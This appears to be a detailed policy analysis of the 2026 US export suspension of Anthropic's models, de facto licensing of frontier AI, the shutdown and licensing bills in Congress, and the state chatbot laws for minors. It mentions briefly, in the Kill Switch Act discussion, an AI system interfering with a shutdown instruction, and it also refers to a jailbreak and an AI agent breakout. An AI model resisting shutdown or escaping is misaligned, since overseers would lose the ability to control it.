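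The regulation does give the government some basis for a broad control. It applies to these organisations "wherever located", and it covers the risk of diversion as well as direct sales. A GRU officer would probably conceal the affiliation when registering, and a ban on users in Russia would do little if the officer could open an account in Paris under a false name. The government could argue that Anthropic did not know who its users were, and that only a broad control would keep the model from these organisations.

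That argument would also justify barring Americans, since the same officer could pose as one, yet the letter left Anthropic free to serve them. It also barred people whom nobody suspected, including Anthropic's own staff, whose identities the company knew. BIS may require a licence for "specific" exports under this regulation, and that word is hard to read as covering access by every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but says that a worldwide requirement on these grounds is unprecedented.

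A licence wasn't a realistic alternative to a shutdown either. Under the regulation, officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Even if they had been willing to grant licences, Anthropic could hardly have applied separately for each of millions of users.

The emerging-technology provision has no list of countries, so it might support a wider ban. But the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the president to set up a regular process in which several departments identify such technologies together. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had followed that process and given the required public notice, and if not, what allowed it to skip them.

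According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because is-informed letters don't always follow the procedure for licences. That may well be true of a letter under the military-intelligence regulation, but it doesn't explain how the department could use the emerging-technology provision without the joint process set out at the start of the same section. The government may therefore have one ground that is too narrow for the ban and another whose procedure it did not follow.

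### Acting first and arguing later

Some export lawyers are more sympathetic. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the view that officials who fear a jailbreak should stop exports first and settle the technical questions afterwards. The argument is that a mistaken ban can be lifted within days (this one ended within weeks), but a capability can't be taken back once a hostile intelligence service has it.

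Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, identifies a choice between two tests underlying this argument. Controls will be rare if officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do something new, but nearly every frontier model is a candidate if they ask only whether it has a sensitive ability. Hoefer takes the second test seriously because waiting for proof that an ability is new may mean waiting too long. The second test is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to track every rival model.

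The government seems to have applied neither test consistently. If the ability was the problem, the other models that could do the same things should have received letters. Nobody has published evidence that Fable 5 was worse than they were. Kessler told the committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Perhaps CAISI changed its assessment, or officials relied on something else. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the government never raised this.

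In court, the government would ask for deference. Judges are reluctant to second-guess officials who say that a foreign power might exploit something, especially when the evidence is secret. The 2018 act also helps the government because it exempts decisions under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. A challenger therefore has to show something more basic, such as a breach of the Constitution or an action clearly beyond the department's powers. But the central question, what "export" and "release" mean, is one of law, and since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of accepting an agency's reading. Judges may still give weight to BIS's reading of its own regulations, but a reading that BIS adopted overnight and that contradicted three of its published opinions would not deserve much.

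The letter was probably unlawful as applied to ordinary users, and the case against it is clearest for foreigners living in the United States. It was easier to defend as applied to employees who could access the weights. No court has decided the question, and a judge shown classified evidence of a real attack might look for a way to uphold the ban.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the shutdown had cut off Legion's developers in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not win back ground lost to competitors while the model was unavailable.

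Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against its enforcement. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that Fable 5's output was protected as informational material. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also worried about the precedent and asked what would stop the government from doing the same to a company like OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

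The controls ended a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that the company had voluntarily dropped its claims. No court has therefore ruled on any of the questions above, and no judgment prevents the department from sending another letter. Future disputes may also end without a ruling, because a developer that is losing money every day has good reason to settle quickly, and once it settles, its customers have little left to sue about.

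### Was it retaliation?

The government had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin called the record offered to justify these measures "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Lin found officials wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised them. In a separate Washington case about a different rule, however, a divided appeals panel has so far let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain. Law360's *Anthropic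 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider.

The digital-rights group EFF sees the export letter as an escalation of the same campaign, or at best a misguided security measure. It objects that the government did not act against similar models. It also argues that limiting access to software raises free-speech problems, as it did when the government tried to control encryption in the 1990s. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, which made EFF's suspicion more plausible.

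The evidence of retaliation is weaker here than in the Pentagon case. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had no obvious wish to hurt it. The department lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed a particular weakness, and it did not ask the company to change its position on weapons. The government also pressured OpenAI that month to limit the release of GPT-5.6, though only Anthropic received such a letter. Without published criteria, it is hard for the government to show that it would have treated another company the same way.

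### A letter to the hypothetical developer

If the commerce secretary sent the hypothetical developer a similar letter on Friday 12 February 2027, eleven days after its launch, publishing its transparency report, registering in New York and following its own framework would not protect it. A good result in a government test would not protect it either, as Anthropic's experience shows. The two provisions Lutnick cited contain no computing or revenue threshold.

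The chatbot is open to anyone aged 13 or over, and the developer has no reason to know its users' citizenship. To keep serving Americans, the developer would have to find out by that evening. Asking users to tick a box would be quick but would not stop a spy. Checking documents would take weeks and require collecting children's passports or birth certificates. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, so some companies may start asking before they are required to.

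The developer would almost certainly switch the new model off for everyone. If it had kept an older model ready, it could run the same app on that model and stay in business, provided the letter did not also name the older model. Keeping one ready would be a sensible precaution for any launch. The developer's foreign engineers could not work on the new model either, which might slow the repair.

If the new chatbot brought in a tenth of the company's revenue, 18 days offline would cost about $10 million, over three times the largest state fine for a single repeat violation. Ignoring the letter would be far worse, because a wilful violation of the export act can mean a fine of up to $1 million and, for the individuals responsible, up to 20 years in prison. These penalties will worry executives far more than a fine for a late report would, even if their lawyers think the letter is unlawful.

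The department is unlikely to send a letter about cyber weapons over a chatbot that is mediocre at hacking. If someone found a way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of it, the department might have a more natural legal basis, because export law also allows is-informed letters about weapons of mass destruction. It would still have to explain why access to the chatbot was an export. Export law would not help a 13-year-old whom the chatbot had encouraged to self-harm, because it regulates who uses a product, not how the product affects them.

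When the developer replaces its model a few weeks later, the old letter may not cover the new one, because Lutnick's letter named particular models. The developer could try launching the new model without a licence, but it would be wise to call the department first. If it had published the weights on 1 February instead, the letter would achieve little, because the public could already have copied them and the exemption for published software would probably apply.

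## Whether release now needs government approval

On 26 June 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's newest models went offline because of the Commerce Department's letter, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Critics on the left and the right concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models, regardless of what the president's executive order says. They disagree with the administration partly about the facts and partly about what counts as a licence.

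### From notification to recall

Notification means a company informs officials or the public and then proceeds, as with California's transparency report. Registration means a company must put its details on an official list before it operates, as New York and Illinois require of large developers.

Testing means examining the model itself. A bad result may have no legal consequence, as under CAISI's agreements, or a law may impose one. Licensing means that a company may not release a model until an official agrees. Recall means that the government orders a company to withdraw or restrict a model it has already released. Lutnick's June letter had the legal form of a licence requirement, but it worked as a recall for people already using Fable 5.

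A company that needs a licence must wait until officials act, whereas one that only has to notify them can launch even if they do nothing. Compulsory testing can work either way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal that would require CAISI to test every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up. With a small staff and many launches, the rule could easily become a notification requirement in practice.

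The critics' claim is about de facto licensing, in which release needs the government's consent in practice though no law requires it.

### The argument and its critics

The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, makes the fullest case that release now needs government approval in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In its account, the government asks developers for early access to their most capable models and has shown, with Anthropic, that it can take a model away from the public overnight. The institute argues that developers who have watched this happen do what officials ask, and that a company complying under such a threat isn't really volunteering. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but says the steps together amount to one.

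Groups with quite different politics agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post published by the Foundation for American Innovation on the day of OpenAI's preview, said its writer's prediction of involuntary preapproval, made when Trump signed the order, had come true. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the Anthropic directive the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework.

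The Foundation for American Innovation objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. The R Street Institute expects the government's power to withhold approval to outlast this dispute, because any later administration could use it against a company it found inconvenient. The Center for American Progress is most concerned about favouritism. A president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or secretly give one political party early access before an election. There is no evidence that either has happened, but if officials chose partners corruptly under an unpublished procedure, outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

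The administration denies that it licenses anything, in the order's disclaimer and its public statements. By its account, the Anthropic letter dealt with the export of two models after a particular jailbreak, and OpenAI simply agreed to a request. Trump has since encouraged the industry to police itself, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

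Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the largest developers may like this arrangement because it gives them some of the government's legitimacy and a say in which "trusted partners" receive a model early, while smaller competitors struggle to get in. The order sets no end to the partners' early access, so a model could stay limited to them indefinitely. If this is right, developers may cooperate because they expect to benefit, and fear of another letter may matter less than the critics think.

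### GPT-5.6 as a test

By its own account, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it then began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

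OpenAI's chief executive said publicly that the company had wanted to do something else, and the company then waited for clearance. This is good evidence that the request changed what the public could use. The limited preview alone would prove little, because OpenAI had restricted a model to partners before, with GPT-5.4-Cyber. For users, the twelve-day wait had much the same effect as a wait for a licence.

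OpenAI's motive for agreeing is harder to establish. The Center for American Progress infers that the company had taken note of what happened to Anthropic, which is plausible because Fable 5 was still offline on the day of the preview. But no threat to OpenAI has become public, and the company had other reasons to cooperate. That same month, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* praised the executive order as an important step and asked the federal government to build on it. One of its executives told Politico that no lab should decide alone, and that OpenAI would push for mandatory evaluations. A delay of under two weeks was also a small concession in exchange for good relations with an administration that could do the company much more harm.

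In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court refused to treat book distributors' compliance with a Rhode Island commission as voluntary. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and they stopped selling those titles. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court asked whether an official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action. By that standard, a developer could reasonably have understood even a polite request in late June as a threat. Showing this would still require evidence of what officials said to OpenAI, and the company has little reason to supply it.

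### Launches since the summer

There is less public evidence about later models, but most of it suggests that the practice continued. The government's messages clearing partners for early access date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's preview, to 17 September, more than two months after the reported clearance for a broad launch. The first may well concern GPT-5.6, and the last probably concerns a newer model. Altman also said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review.

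Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still using the phrase "de facto" licensing in mid-October, but he also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) give more independent support in *The strongest AI bills yet*, where they wrote in December that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that the White House's SI Force, Trump's task force on superintelligence, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This deadline makes the external evaluation that six companies promised in September's accord look less voluntary.

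However, no other developer has announced receiving a letter like Anthropic's, and GPT-5.6 remains the only clear public example of officials delaying a general launch by request. Officials may have become less demanding, or developers may now settle matters privately before announcing a date. In the second case, few disputes would be visible even if the government's control were very strong.

The term "de facto licensing" seems fair for the few developers whose models approach Mythos in hacking ability, but it is too broad for American chatbots in general, most of which are released without federal review. Even for those few developers, nobody knows what would happen if one refused a government request and released its model anyway.

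The phrase may also make the arrangement sound better for developers than it is. A company with an ordinary licence knows what it may do and can usually contest the licence's revocation. Anthropic reportedly had approval to launch its models but lost them three days later.

### What a lawful licence would need

The president cannot create a licensing system merely by ordering one. Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit for AI models unless it had a plausible basis in statute. The major questions doctrine makes that basis harder to establish. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power over a matter of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Deciding which frontier models the public may use would almost certainly qualify. General statutory language about exports or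 industrial supply is unlikely to be clear enough, though the government could argue that judges should apply the doctrine less strictly to national security.

Even if Congress passed a licensing statute, the First Amendment could be an obstacle. A prior restraint is a government order that prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time and either issue the licence or go to court. The board also had to prove that the film was unprotected, and the court had to rule promptly.

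Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel found that export licences for encryption source code were a prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not a precedent, and the government then relaxed its rules. A model's weights are further from ordinary expression than source code that programmers read and discuss. But a chatbot's replies are words, and its users have their own right to receive information.

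The constitutionality of a licensing rule would depend largely on the grounds for refusing a licence. If officials could refuse only because of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a hospital's network, the rule would resemble product safety law. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require all of the *Freedman* safeguards for a permit unrelated to what speakers would say, but it did require standards clear enough for a court to review. If officials could also consider a chatbot's political answers, the rule would be highly vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. That concern is realistic because the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's content before allowing its release.

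The current arrangement would have difficulty passing even the easier test because its standards are secret. Being voluntary protects it, since officials can deny having refused anyone anything.

For this reason, many critics of de facto licensing want Congress to give the government more formal power. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for compulsory independent evaluations and safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.

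Some developers agree, at least in principle. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November that included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has given the most persuasive reason for a binding rule. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that he described a collective action problem in which a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. Anthropic gave much the same reason for weakening its own policy. A law that binds every developer would reduce that pressure, at least within the United States.

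There are also good arguments against requiring approval. Foreign developers would not have to wait, and an agency with too few testers could delay useful products for months. Just Security adds that making the process mandatory could entrench the companies that already have influence over it. A published standard and a right to appeal would help smaller developers, but the largest could still most easily afford the testing and lawyers.

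### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward four main proposals that would let officials stop a model. They differ most in whether an ordinary launch would have to wait.

| Proposal | Would an ordinary launch wait? | What would let officials stop a model | Who would decide | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | July version in House committees; revised outline in November |
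| AI Kill Switch Act | No | A serious incident that has already occurred | Homeland security secretary | In House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, for government testing | Unacceptable danger | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, for approval | No approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Senate bill, announced 3 December |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) summarises that version, which combines notification, registration and a power of recall. Developers would have to publish a transparency report by launch day, as the states already require. Larger developers would also have to register and undergo a yearly audit, and the largest would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation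 to assess them continually. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, and then to the appeals court. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation.

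The July bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause looks like a response to the Anthropic letter, but it might not have prevented that letter. Lutnick described the problem as an export issue, and a future secretary could do the same.

The states let developers decide when an update needs a new report, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would take that decision away from them. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the publication of its weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed criteria.

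Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would let states keep stronger laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised act as the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills. They say it has no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals only with shutdown and recall. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

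The operator would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the operator could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day.

The list of incidents is narrow, and a jailbreak like the one Amazon reported in June would not qualify by itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also questions whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because that incident began in structured testing and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

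The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would go much further. Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or even use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how quickly a developer increases its models' capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and describes the bill's emergency power as targeted and meant for serious and immediate danger.

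The commerce secretary would get that emergency power almost at once, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the main testing rules would apply from September 2028. Developers could release several generations of models before then.

Of the four, Hashim and colleagues call only Schiff's MONITOR Act a full licensing regime. Targeted News Service lists it among the releases of 3 December. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. Like the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

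### Prospects in the new Congress

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act to pass before that date. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. A major law looks unlikely in the few weeks that remain.

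The next Congress will be more sympathetic to these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports incoming Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Some Republicans are interested too, including sponsors of these bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that, while Republicans still controlled the Senate, negotiators there were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but override state AI laws.

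Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all agreed with one another. Overriding a presidential veto with every seat in Congress filled would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 votes beyond their own in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Trump has shown no wish to sign such a law. When AI executives asked for a slower pace in September, he replied that strong regulation would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also needs a statute less than most presidents would, because he can already influence launches without published criteria or regular court review.

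The Associated Press found that Democrats also have no clear consensus yet on the core of a bill, on state law or on whether the Senate should create a new AI committee. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions. An incident reporting rule or an emergency shutdown power seems more likely to pass in 2027 than a licence requirement for every advanced model, though another serious breakout by AI agents could change that quickly.

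### The invented release under the MONITOR Act

The hypothetical developer plans to launch its chatbot on 1 February 2027, before the MONITOR Act could realistically become law. If the Act were already in force and set its threshold for an advanced model at the 10^26 operations used in the state laws, the developer's model, at 3 × 10^26, would need approval. A threshold based on dangerous abilities might not cover a chatbot that is mediocre at hacking, but the developer would also need to test the chatbot's biological knowledge before relying on that exclusion.

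The developer would give an independent verification organisation access to the model, and the regulator would use the evaluation to decide. Assuming the evaluation took 60 days and the decision another 30, the developer would need to have a model ready for testing by 3 November 2026. If it had planned to finish in January, it would miss its launch date. If the chatbot raises revenue by a tenth, as assumed earlier, a 90-day delay would mean about $49 million in lost or postponed sales. That is far more than any fine the company is likely to face under the state laws, so it would have a strong incentive to start safety testing early.

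The developer also plans to replace the model within weeks. If the replacement needed its own 90-day approval, the developer would have to submit it before the first chatbot launched or abandon the plan. An exemption for small updates would help, but small updates could add up to a large unapproved change, as they can under the state laws.

If the regulator refused approval, a right to sue might not help the developer much, because a court could take a year to decide and the model would be out of date by then. The developer would need written reasons, a chance to fix the problem and a ruling within weeks. A missed deadline by the regulator could do almost as much damage as a refusal, so the act's rule for missed deadlines would matter a great deal to the developer.

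With approval, the developer could launch in every state, though it would still have to file the reports that California, New York and Illinois require. Approval based on catastrophic risk would give parents little reason to think the chatbot was safe for a 13-year-old. Separate bills and a growing number of state laws address children's safety.

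## Chatbot laws that protect users and minors

The state laws on frontier models address catastrophes rather than harm to individual users, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm. Other state laws regulate how chatbots treat users. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, counted 12 states with some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Since then, California and New York have passed much stricter laws for minors.

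### California's SB 243

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, so marketing it as an assistant doesn't exempt it. The law has no computing or revenue threshold. The operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available to a user in California, must comply.

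If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it isn't. Someone who opens an app labelled "AI assistant" is probably not misled, so the operator may not have to notify that user. Every operator must warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

The rule on suicide is stricter. An operator can't lawfully launch or run a chatbot, for adults or children, without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details. However, no official has to approve the protocol, and the law sets no minimum success rate. A protocol that recognises explicit statements but misses most indirect ones might comply with the law's wording and still fail many users.

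From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report will describe the operator's protocols and give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, and the office will publish data from the reports. The numbers will be hard to interpret, since a high count could mean that many users are in distress, that the operator is good at noticing distress or that its filter is oversensitive.

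Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The minimum matters because a single user's loss may be small or hard to prove. If 5,000 users each showed an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $5 million. But a user whose only complaint is a missing notice might struggle to show any injury.

When an operator knew a user was a minor, SB 243 also required it to disclose that the user was talking to AI, send a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct encouragement to engage in sexual conduct. An operator could avoid much of this by not learning its users' ages.

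### Adam's Law

California has replaced those three duties with SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, and whose parents sued OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). A legislative committee analysis lists the California Chamber of Commerce among the bill's opponents.

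The replacement seems to leave operators with fewer specific duties towards known minors in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026, unless another statute fills the gap. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the old duties without setting a later date for their removal. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of the new requirements start on 1 July. The gap looks like a drafting mistake. The suicide protocol will still apply to users of every age.

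From July, an operator that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified one. It must consider physical and financial harm, severe emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must also take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it finds. SB 53 has no such requirement. The operator carries out the assessment itself, but a prosecutor can later argue that its mitigation was unreasonable.

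Adam's Law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. Replacing the underlying model with a better one would nearly always qualify, whatever the company called the change.

For users under 18, the law also requires the chatbot, by default, to send no push notifications and to limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. The chatbot can't use earlier conversations in later ones, but the operator may allow this for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective guardrails. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

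The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, discouraging the child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern, or giving praise out of proportion to the context. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent, give the child an easy way to reach a crisis line, or both. It may not notify a parent if this would risk serious harm to the child.

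Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a faulty update left memory switched on for 10,000 younger children, the maximum for one negligent violation would be $50 million, 50 times the largest fine for a violation of SB 53. A harmed child can also sue, but only for actual harm, and any emotional harm must amount to serious distress. SB 243's $1,000 minimum doesn't apply to these claims, so on this point the new law is less favorable to children than the rules it replaced.

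### New York's two laws

New York's first AI companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* quotes its definition, which covers systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". One defining feature is remembering earlier conversations. Operators must tell every user at the start, and at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they aren't communicating with a human. They must also have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. WSHU (2025) reports that fines will help fund suicide prevention. Only the attorney general can enforce the law (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*).

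The second law, which Governor Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, adds Article 48 and has a much broader definition. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses" through a natural language interface. It lists 12 categories of unsafe features, some of which concern plainly dangerous output, such as encouragement to self-harm, sexually explicit material, or advice to keep conversations secret. Others concern the chatbot's manner. It may not suggest to a minor that it is alive or has emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship, flatter the user, present opinions as its own, or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings.

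An operator may provide these features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and doesn't know the user to be a minor. An adult who refuses an age check therefore gets the same restricted chatbot as a minor. This closes the loophole in SB 243 that gave companies a reason not to ask users their age.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithms trained on it. Users get no express right to sue. An earlier version of the bill would have let injured users claim punitive damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

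Reports differ on when Article 48 takes effect. The Paypers gives 1 June 2027, but the bill's text gives 1 January, as does The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Bot Mutiny notes that the governor's approval memo may change the date. New York rewrote the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it, so a later date is possible, but relying on one would be risky for a company.

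| Law | Chatbots it covers | Main duties | Who can sue | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Those capable of meeting social needs | Notice if users would be misled; suicide protocol; yearly report | Injured users | January 2026; reports from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Same definition, with exceptions for some colleges and workplaces | Age checks; risk assessment; restricted settings for children; audits | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm | January 2027; most duties from July 2027 |
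| New York Article 47 | Those designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Attorney general | November 2025 |
| New York Article 48 | Nearly any conversational AI | No unsafe features for minors or users of unchecked age | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 under its text |

### Other states and Congress

Connecticut, Washington, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon regulate conversational AI services, according to Cravath lawyers interviewed by Slaughter and May. Hawaii has since joined them. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* describes narrower laws in Nevada and Utah on chatbots in mental health services, laws in Maine and Utah on passing chatbots off as humans, and an Illinois ban on AI talking directly to clients in therapy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data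 protection, expects that other states may copy California's or New York's approach next year, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

Congress had not passed a comparable law by the time New York acted. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one prominent proposal, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. California and New York are more permissive because they let minors use chatbots with some features removed.

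### Which chatbots count as companions

General assistants are the most important hard case because far more people use them than use dedicated companion apps. One person may use an assistant mostly for recipes and spreadsheets, while another talks to it every night about a divorce. If the assistant remembers these conversations and responds warmly, it seems capable of meeting a social need, so SB 243 and Adam's Law probably cover it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that general-purpose products may face continuing uncertainty.

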